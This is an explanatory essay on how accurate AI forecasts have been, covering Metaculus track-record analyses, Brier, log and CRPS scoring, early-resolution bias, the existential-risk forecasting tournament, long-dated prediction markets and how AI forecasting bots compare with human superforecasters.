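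The panel's other answers support this reading. LEAP also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expect AI to handle a full day's software work about 20 years before it meets the AGI definition. If they expected slow progress in general, they would have given a later date for the software tasks too.

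But some of the disagreement is about AI itself. Experts and superforecasters expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. Forecasters who underestimate progress over a few months may also underestimate it over a decade. The panel also believes that skill at software will take 20 years to spread to every office job, and many Metaculus forecasters would probably disagree.

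The two forecasts were made at different times, which also exaggerates today's gap between them. LEAP surveyed its panel before Metaculus's median date for general AI moved almost three years earlier, and the panel's forecasts may have changed since then too. Panel members had already raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 since the summer of 2025, and superforecasters raised theirs more than experts did.

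Nobody has asked the same people to forecast dates for both definitions, which would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. Until someone does, a forecaster can roughly judge the effect of the wording by comparing their own definition, such as "AI that can do 90% of remote jobs", with each set of criteria. For that definition, the Metaculus median is probably too early, because exams and a Turing test are easier than most jobs, though the robot condition may delay it enough to compensate. LEAP's date is probably too late, because its definition allows no exceptions among occupations.

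## Checking Metaculus on AI questions that have resolved

Neither AGI question has resolved, so anyone checking Metaculus's accuracy on AI has to rely on narrower questions, such as what the best score on a benchmark will be by December. By 2023, 152 of these had resolved. Analysts drew quite different conclusions, partly because they chose different questions, scoring rules and times to read the forecast.

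### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

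log score = ln *p*(outcome)

Here higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The same forecaster gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Log if right | Log if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
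| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The penalty for being wrong at 99% confidence is about 1.5 times the penalty at 80% under the Brier score, and nearly three times under the log score. Under either rule, forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus bases all its current scores on the log score.

For a question about a number or a date, the log score is the natural log of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome. If the question's range is rescaled from 0 to 1, a flat curve has a height of 1 everywhere and scores ln 1 = 0. A curve twice as high at the outcome scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

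The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*, from 0 to 1

*F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or lower. *H*(*x*) is 0 when *x* is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. The CRPS is the average Brier score over all questions of the form "will the result be *x* or lower?", and lower is again better.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the top score on a benchmark will be between 20% and 60%, with every value in that range equally likely, and the result is 50%. The forecast's CRPS is 0.058, where lower is better. A flat forecast from 0% to 100% would have scored 0.083. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the outcome, so someone certain of 40% would have scored 0.10, which is worse than the flat forecast.

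### Why a score needs a baseline

A Brier score of 0.09 can reflect less skill than one of 0.20, even though lower scores are better, because the score also depends on how many of the questions resolve yes. If only 10% do, a person who answers 10% every time, without reading the questions, scores 0.09. If half do, the best constant answer scores 0.25, so scoring 0.20 takes some knowledge.

The usual baselines are 50% for a yes-or-no question and a flat probability distribution for a numeric one. Both are easy to beat. A stricter baseline for yes-or-no questions is the share of similar questions that resolved yes, although nobody knows that share exactly in advance. For numeric questions, a fair baseline would be an extension of the recent trend.

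Scores also depend on when the forecast was made. Forecasts usually improve as the answer becomes obvious, so a score taken just before resolution looks better than an average over the whole time the question was open. In March 2023, the Community Prediction's Brier score on all topics was 0.092 at resolution and about 0.126 averaged over time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a more recent Brier score for the Metaculus community, 0.084, on a set of questions where the best language model scored 0.161. The comparison is useful because both forecast the same events. But the questions weren't limited to AI, and the Community Prediction has done much worse on AI than on other subjects.

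### Events and numbers up to 2021

According to Open Philanthropy (2023), a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The review used the forecasts as they stood a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer was clear.

The evidence for a bias came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The community's forecast probabilities added up to about 17 expected events, but only 11 happened. If the questions were independent, a result that low would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. They probably weren't independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once, and this makes the evidence weaker.

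The Brier score on these questions was 0.203, almost exactly what perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected with the same mix of probabilities. The forecasters had expected one and a half times as many events as took place, but this overestimate was not apparent from the score. Someone who knew beforehand that 27% of the events would happen, and gave that probability every time, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196.

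Some of the events failed to happen for incidental reasons, like those that could delay the resolution of the weakly general AI question. Either nobody attempted the task, or a team met the technical requirement but not the requirement to submit the result to a journal.

On the 16 questions about numbers, the forecasters had a different problem, which was overconfidence. Half of the outcomes should have landed between the forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles, but only 2 did. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, two or fewer would land there about once in 500 tries. The forecasters didn't lean towards optimism or pessimism, as eight results implied faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight implied the reverse. The two outcomes inside the range were both counts of research papers, which usually follow a steady trend.

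Date questions were the hardest to interpret. Seven of 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. This isn't strong evidence that AI was beating expectations, because a date question can resolve only once the event has happened, so the count left out events that were late and still hadn't happened. Of the five events that forecasters had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, only two had.

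*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examines the same problem on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. A question like "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve yes tomorrow, but it can't resolve no until 2030, so a sample of resolved questions contains too many events that happened early. Of 2,018 Metaculus events, only 35 (1.7%) had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but they visibly changed the site's calibration curve. A fair check uses only questions whose deadline has passed, whether they resolved yes or no.

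### Was Metaculus "near chance"?

In March 2023, an outside analysis reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on questions in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, a figure taken from the site's track-record page. The analysis called this close to random. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. About 37% of the category's yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, and always answering 37% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community.

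Metaculus replied that the category included only a small share of its AI questions. Its staff added three related categories, which brought the total to 64 yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users) and 88 questions about numbers or dates (13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users). They also scored the Metaculus Prediction, a separate aggregate that gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%.

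| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The staff also argued that 0.207 can be a good score on hard questions. A forecaster who gives a 30% probability to events that really have a 30% chance will average 0.21. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

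Metaculus was right about the sample, since the community beat the 50% baseline by 17% when the questions came from four categories instead of one. The simulation is less persuasive, because it tests whether the community was calibrated, and the complaint was that its forecasts contained little information. Someone who answers 37% to every question can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which events will happen. If about 37% of the questions in the larger set also resolved yes, the community beat that constant answer by only 11%. That is a difference of about 0.025 in the average score, and luck could easily move the average that much on 64 questions.

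The result for numbers and dates is firmer. The community's CRPS was 44% below the baseline, and Metaculus calculated a chance of less than 0.1% that this was luck. The baseline is a flat curve, which gives as much probability to absurd values as to sensible ones, so it is easier to beat than a coin toss. The result therefore doesn't mean that forecasters knew more about numbers than about events, although the staff's summary suggests they did. The community was also overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and the Metaculus Prediction increased this overconfidence by making the forecasts more extreme.

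Neither side's headline number shows how far ahead the forecasts were useful. Scores for the yes-or-no AI questions in 2023 show this better:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

On AI questions, the Community Prediction made a year ahead was no better than answering 50%. Across all topics, it scored 0.145 a year ahead. Thirteen questions are too few to show that the community can't forecast AI a year ahead, but they give no reason to trust that it can. The Metaculus Prediction did much better. It also appeared to do better the further ahead it forecast, probably because the few long-running questions were easier for it.

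### Benchmarks compared with other measures

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money for the best forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. Javier Prieto, in an analysis for Open Philanthropy, checked where each outcome fell on the Metaculus Prediction's probability curve when the question closed. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

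All the questions together showed no bias. Separating them by subject did:

- For benchmarks, progress was faster than forecast.
- Computing hardware and the number of new research papers both grew more slowly than forecast.
- Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, also came in a little low, but by no more than chance could explain.

The errors had roughly cancelled out in the total. Prieto doubted that the results showed AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged behind, because several of the other measures had little to do with AI. One hardware question concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no graphics chips. Counts of papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. The largest hardware misses came from a jump in chip prices, probably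 because of the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining. The benchmark result is therefore the most informative of the three.

Forecasters in a contest outside Metaculus made a similar error. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected in 2021 that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%.

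Accuracy in the Open Philanthropy tournament was poor. The average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about numbers and dates. If both figures use natural logarithms, forecasters typically gave the actual outcome about twice the probability density that a flat distribution would, compared with nearly nine times for the site as a whole. Part of the gap exists because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus and left forecasters with less information.

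About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve. That is better than it sounds, because even perfect forecasts don't always beat one. For example, a forecast that gives the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat a flat curve on only two rolls in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up.

The overestimates were large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would be below the 10th only one time in five. Having more forecasters didn't help either, at least between 25 and 100 per question.

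### Forecasts for the end of 2025

These studies end in mid-2023, and most of their questions resolved before GPT-4 or soon after it. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, provides a more recent test. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

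Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Metaculus hosted nearly all the same questions, so its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* allows a comparison. However, only 8 to 15 people had forecast each question below when these medians were recorded in early 2025.

| Question | Before | Survey median | Metaculus | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, typical expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
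| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | – | 0.6% |

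On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey's forecasts were off by 10 points on average and Metaculus's by 12. The survey's were 7 points too low on balance, and Metaculus's were 5 points too high. The tendency to underestimate benchmark scores had disappeared, at least among people who followed AI closely enough to answer.

The survey's near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that this was already above the median of the forecasts made before the announcement. Those forecasts turned out about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high, but pooled together they gave 40%. OpenAI's score also came from its own testing, while Epoch's tests decided the outcome. The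 highest score Epoch found for o3 was 18.7%, so forecasters had extrapolated from a starting point that was too high.

The opposite happened with Cybench. The survey gave the best existing score as 35% because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%. Some respondents also expected companies to keep quiet about good hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The largest forecasting error was on revenue. An outdated starting figure explains some of it, since the three companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4×, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8×. Many respondents had extrapolated a trend of 2× to 3× a year.

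Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The usual view is that people make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating usefulness.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and a little over a third did. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, which is very close to the 80% expected from good calibration and far better than the 2 out of 16 in 2021. For revenue, 58% did. But many respondents gave intervals for the same outcome, so the five benchmarks amount to only five tests.

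The score on a small set of questions can depend heavily on how one of them is resolved, as it does for the survey's three questions on OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risk. Epoch counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest had at first expected to treat the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risk as unresolvable. Excluding that question improves the score to 0.14.

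### Forecasts for 2026

In the October 2026 review of AI forecasts that found almost everyone too slow, Todd included formal predictions made from August 2025 onwards as a member of the LEAP panel:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
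| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were already higher than most of the panel's. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, as developments they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

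Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. The first is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so many forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is thinking in percentage points. When scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

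This comparison has a version of the early-resolution problem. The forecasts are for 31 December and the measures keep rising, so a forecast can prove too low in April but can't prove too high until the year ends. Todd's own median for the industry's revenue, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high. The overall tally may therefore look more one-sided now than it will by January, though the FrontierMath and programming misses are far too large for this to matter.

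Although some forecasts were too cautious, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### One bias or several

No single correction, such as "Metaculus is too slow on AI", fits the results. The early columns below cover Metaculus users and the last covers other groups, so changes across a row may partly reflect who was forecasting.

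| What people forecast | Metaculus, questions resolved by 2023 | Metaculus, for the end of 2025 | Other groups, for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | too low | slightly too high on balance | far too low |
| Developments by a deadline | too many expected | – | – |
| AI companies' revenue | – | far too low | too low |
| Research papers and hardware | too high | – | – |

Forecasts of FrontierMath scores went from too high to too low within a few months. In early 2025, a handful of Metaculus users expected a score of 66% by the end of that year, which was 25 points too high. A few months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than 60 points too low. The first forecast came after a sudden jump in scores, and the second came before another. In both cases, forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the previous few months, though two forecasts by different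 people can't establish that.

Forecasters' most consistent error was underestimating revenue, which they did in both years. But two years of exceptional growth at a few companies is weak evidence for raising every revenue forecast, especially once forecasters have seen the results and adjusted.

The evidence for overconfidence about numbers is stronger. Only 2 of 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the community's forecasts. Taken literally, this would mean that the community's ranges should have been about four times as wide, but with so few questions, the right factor could be as low as 1.3. The 2025 benchmark intervals had good coverage, which suggests that forecasters do better when they have a recent score and a clear trend to work from.

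A reader of a Metaculus AI forecast can first look up resolved questions of the same type, keeping only those whose deadlines have passed. If outcomes often fell outside the ranges forecast for those questions, the reader should widen the current forecast's range before moving its centre. For a yes-or-no question, lowering the probability makes sense when the question can resolve yes only if someone runs a special test or publishes a result.

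More evidence is due within weeks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced a follow-up to the AI Digest survey, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. The follow-up will test whether people who had seen the 2025 results raised their revenue forecasts enough.

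## Judging forecasts that resolve years ahead

Most of Metaculus's record comes from forecasts made less than a year before the answer, while a forecast of AGI may take decades to check. By March 2023, few of the site's yes-or-no questions on any subject had run long enough to test a distant forecast:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 |
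| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 |

The five-year score is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but eight questions are too few to support a conclusion. One forecast of 90% for an event that doesn't happen adds 0.10 to the average of eight scores. Only one of the questions scored three years ahead was in the AI category.

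The five-year count should be higher now, because questions from 2020 and 2021 have since reached that age. But even the oldest forecasts on the site are only 11 years old. AI questions have been especially slow to resolve. By March 2023, 50 of the 199 questions in the AI category had resolved, and the category's questions were due to resolve an average of 30 years after opening.

Forecasts from before Metaculus are a poor substitute. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy in 2019, observed that writers argue for or against it by listing a few old predictions that came true or failed. A proper study would collect many forecasts and wait at least ten years. Muehlhauser instead searched for large collections of old forecasts, but the forecasts he found were often too vague to score, rarely gave probabilities and usually had no simple baseline for comparison.

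### Why early results make forecasters look slow

Long-range questions that have already resolved mostly concern events that came early, the same problem that affected the date questions in the 2021 review.

Imagine that Metaculus opened ten questions in January 2022, each asking when a different AI milestone would occur. For every one, forecasters spread their probability evenly over the ten years to the end of 2031, which makes their median the end of 2026. They turn out to be perfectly calibrated, with one milestone in the middle of each year. Someone who checks only the resolved questions would find:

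| Checked at the end of | Questions resolved | Average date of resolved milestones | Forecasters appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | mid-2023 | 3.5 years too slow |
| 2026 | 5 | mid-2024 | 2.5 years too slow |
| 2028 | 7 | mid-2025 | 1.5 years too slow |
| 2031 | 10 | end of 2026 | correct |

The effect can even make forecasts that are too early look too late. If the milestones came only every two years, from January 2023 to January 2041, the forecasters' medians would be five years too early on average. But at the end of 2026, only the milestones of January 2023 and January 2025 would have happened, and for those two the medians would be three years too late on average.

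A fairer check compares the number of events the forecasters expected by now with the number that happened, including on questions that are still open. The forecasters gave each milestone a 50% chance of occurring by the end of 2026, so they expected five of the ten by then. If one milestone occurred each year, five happened, matching the forecast. If one occurred every two years, only two happened, and the comparison correctly shows that the forecasters expected progress too soon.

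### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Forecasts ought to get worse the further ahead they look. The pseudonymous researcher niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, tested this on about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site. They ranged from a day to ten years before resolution, and niplav compared them in three ways:

- Across all forecasts, the correlation between Brier score and time to resolution was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. A positive number means that more distant forecasts were worse.
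- Between questions, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.05, so questions that ran for longer had, if anything, slightly better scores.
- Within a single question, forecasts made closer to resolution were generally more accurate on both sites.

Long-range questions are often about different things than short-range ones, so the first two results don't mean that people predict events five years ahead as well as events five days ahead. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that a company will release a model next month and a 3% chance that people will be living on Mars by 2031. If neither happens, the short-range forecast scores 0.36 and the long-range one a much better 0.0009, although it took no special foresight. The same problem probably explains why the Community Prediction looked better three years ahead than one year ahead in 2023. The three-year figure came from a much smaller set of questions.

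Dillon found a similar pattern in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (2021), but considered the conclusions limited. The comparison within questions is more useful to someone reading an AGI forecast because it holds the subject constant. It implies that the forecast should improve as the date approaches, but doesn't show how accurate the forecast is now.

niplav also tried to estimate the point at which forecasts become no better than guessing. For all Metaculus forecasts together, one type of curve put it at 3.6 years and another at one day. Within questions, the average estimates ran from about four years to more than 10<sup>20</sup> years. Estimates this far apart can't tell a reader how far to trust a forecast. niplav adds that forecasts over several decades could be much worse than the data suggests, because small random events have time to add up and forecasters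 have less information to go on.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Asking the same people questions that resolve soon and questions that resolve years ahead gives a better idea of whether skill at one carries over to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages over four months. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

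The 172 questions ranged from AI benchmarks and the cost of hydrogen to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

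| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as one, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

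Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither group generally underestimated technological progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Predicting faster progress for every technology in response to the AI results would have made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

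Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. Still, a forecaster looking two or three years ahead should have a good reason for departing from a trend line.

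The institute then compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters didn't share a distinctive view of the long-term risks. But with only 38 questions, luck had a large effect on the accuracy scores, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, and not whether they are right.

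More of the questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What a distant score is worth

People have less reason to work on a forecast when the reward is far away. The autumn Metaculus Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, so forecasters can learn their results, and perhaps win money, within about four months. A forecast on a question that resolves in 2050 may not be scored for 24 years.

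To offset this, Metaculus ranks users over periods of several years as well as single years, so that longer questions can count towards a medal. It also sometimes rewards useful comments, which readers can judge straight away. A 2022 Metaculus tournament asked for the same statistics 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, so that each set of questions produced some early scores. These measures give people a reason to take part, but Metaculus still can't reward accurate forecasts about 2050 until those questions resolve.

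#### Money tied up in a market

In a real-money prediction market, a trader who holds a contract for years gives up the interest the money could have earned. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in nine years if an event has happened by then, and a trader puts the chance at 50%. At 4% interest, 35 cents grows to 50 cents in nine years (0.35 × 1.04<sup>9</sup> = 0.50), so the trader should pay no more than 35 cents for the contract. The limit is 48 cents for a contract that pays in one year and 23 cents for one that pays in 20.

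Adding the lost interest back does not reliably correct a long-range price, because interest also discourages people from betting against the event. The same trader would pay at most 35 cents for the opposite contract, which costs about 65 cents when the original costs 35 and about 35 cents when the original costs 65. At any price between those two, the trader has no reason to buy either contract. A price of 40 or 60 cents is therefore compatible with traders who believe the probability is 50%.

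Unlikely events can stay overpriced for the same reason. If an event has a 2% chance but its contract trades at 10 cents, betting against it costs 90 cents and returns 98 cents on average. Over nine years, that gain is less than 1% a year.

An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on open positions, as the US exchange Kalshi began to do in 2024. If it pays the full 4%, the trader in the example gives up no interest and can pay up to 50 cents. If it pays 3%, the limit is about 46 cents.

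Even with 4% interest from the exchange, a trader who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would pay only about 30 cents. Skilled forecasters are especially likely to have better uses for their money. In Alexander's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of a forecasting company says that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Anyone who can do that has little reason to lock money up until 2035. Interest also doesn't help a trader who expects AGI to make money far less useful or to kill everyone.

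### Shorter questions and conditional questions

Forecasters can predict nearer events that would change their minds about a long-range question, rather than waiting for it to resolve. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, and an even chance that AI agents can complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2027. If success would raise the AGI forecast to 55% and failure would lower it to 25%, the shorter question is worth asking. If the forecast would move only to 42% or 38%, people would learn little about AGI from the shorter question, however accurately they predict it.

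The link between the two questions is harder to check than either forecast seems to be. The 2027 result would show whether the forecaster understood software agents, but the 55% estimate would remain untested until 2035. Such links can also be wrong. In the Metaculus question on weakly general AI, pronoun puzzles and school mathematics serve as signs of general ability, but most people did not conclude that AGI had arrived when models learned to do both.

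Forecasters can state the link directly by answering a conditional question, such as "If agents can complete the project by the end of 2027, what is the chance of AGI by 2035?" Their answers can reveal an inconsistency immediately. If a forecaster gives agents a 50% chance of completing the project in time, the forecasts of AGI given success and given failure must average to the overall forecast. Forecasts of 55% and 35% average to 45%, so they would be inconsistent with an overall forecast of 40%. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met, and if it is met, they still have to wait until 2035.

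Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition fails. On a long question, traders might tie up money for years and then just get it back.

A conditional forecast can also mislead a policymaker who wants to know what a policy would cause, because it only estimates what tends to happen alongside that policy. For example, forecasters might expect AGI sooner if governments restrict AI training in 2028. They could be right even if restrictions slow AI down, because governments are most likely to act when AGI already looks close.

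Alexander describes a possible solution in which forecasters make a separate forecast for every combination of the other factors that matter. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with real policies. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI policy, which lacks a game's fixed rules.

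### AI forecasters

AI forecasting systems can answer many questions quickly and cheaply. One of them, FutureSearch, took five minutes and $8 to read 212 sources and give Alexander a forecast for 2040. A team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. The usefulness of these systems for questions that resolve years ahead depends on whether they are accurate beyond the short-term questions researchers have tested them on.

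#### FutureEval

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison of bots with human forecasters. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament. From January to April, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events due by May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots, and Metaculus ran the rest.

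Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another. It picked the bots by their results on the questions the professionals hadn't answered, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared 99.

The bot team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. The points are differences in log score multiplied by 100, so a gap of 1.25 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. The 20-point gap in spring 2025 meant about 18% less.

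The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. Wilson reports that only four professionals did so in the summer tournament, where the teams' scores were almost equal.

Adding more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament finished 12 points behind the professionals. Many bots use the same few models, so their mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, and the weaker bots pull the average down.

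#### The autumn results

By autumn 2026, AI had roughly matched superforecasters on another test. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best AI system scored 68.8 on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, while superforecasters scored 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Someone who gave a 68.9% probability to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would score 68.9, which is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

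In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on the same questions, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. About a month earlier, Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. In November, Alexander concluded that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

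The ForecastBench comparison is less direct than the one in FutureEval because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for differences in the questions' difficulty, but its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. A new round with superforecasters was due in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, and it admits that its sample is small.

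On some ForecastBench questions, AI systems see a market's current price before they answer. *The copier line* reports that none of 527 entries demonstrably beat the price it was shown, and 437 did significantly worse. An AI can therefore do well partly by staying close to the market. That wouldn't help with an event nine years away, because there may be no market for it, or the market's price may reflect interest rates as much as traders' beliefs.

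#### Forecasting further ahead

Like people, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

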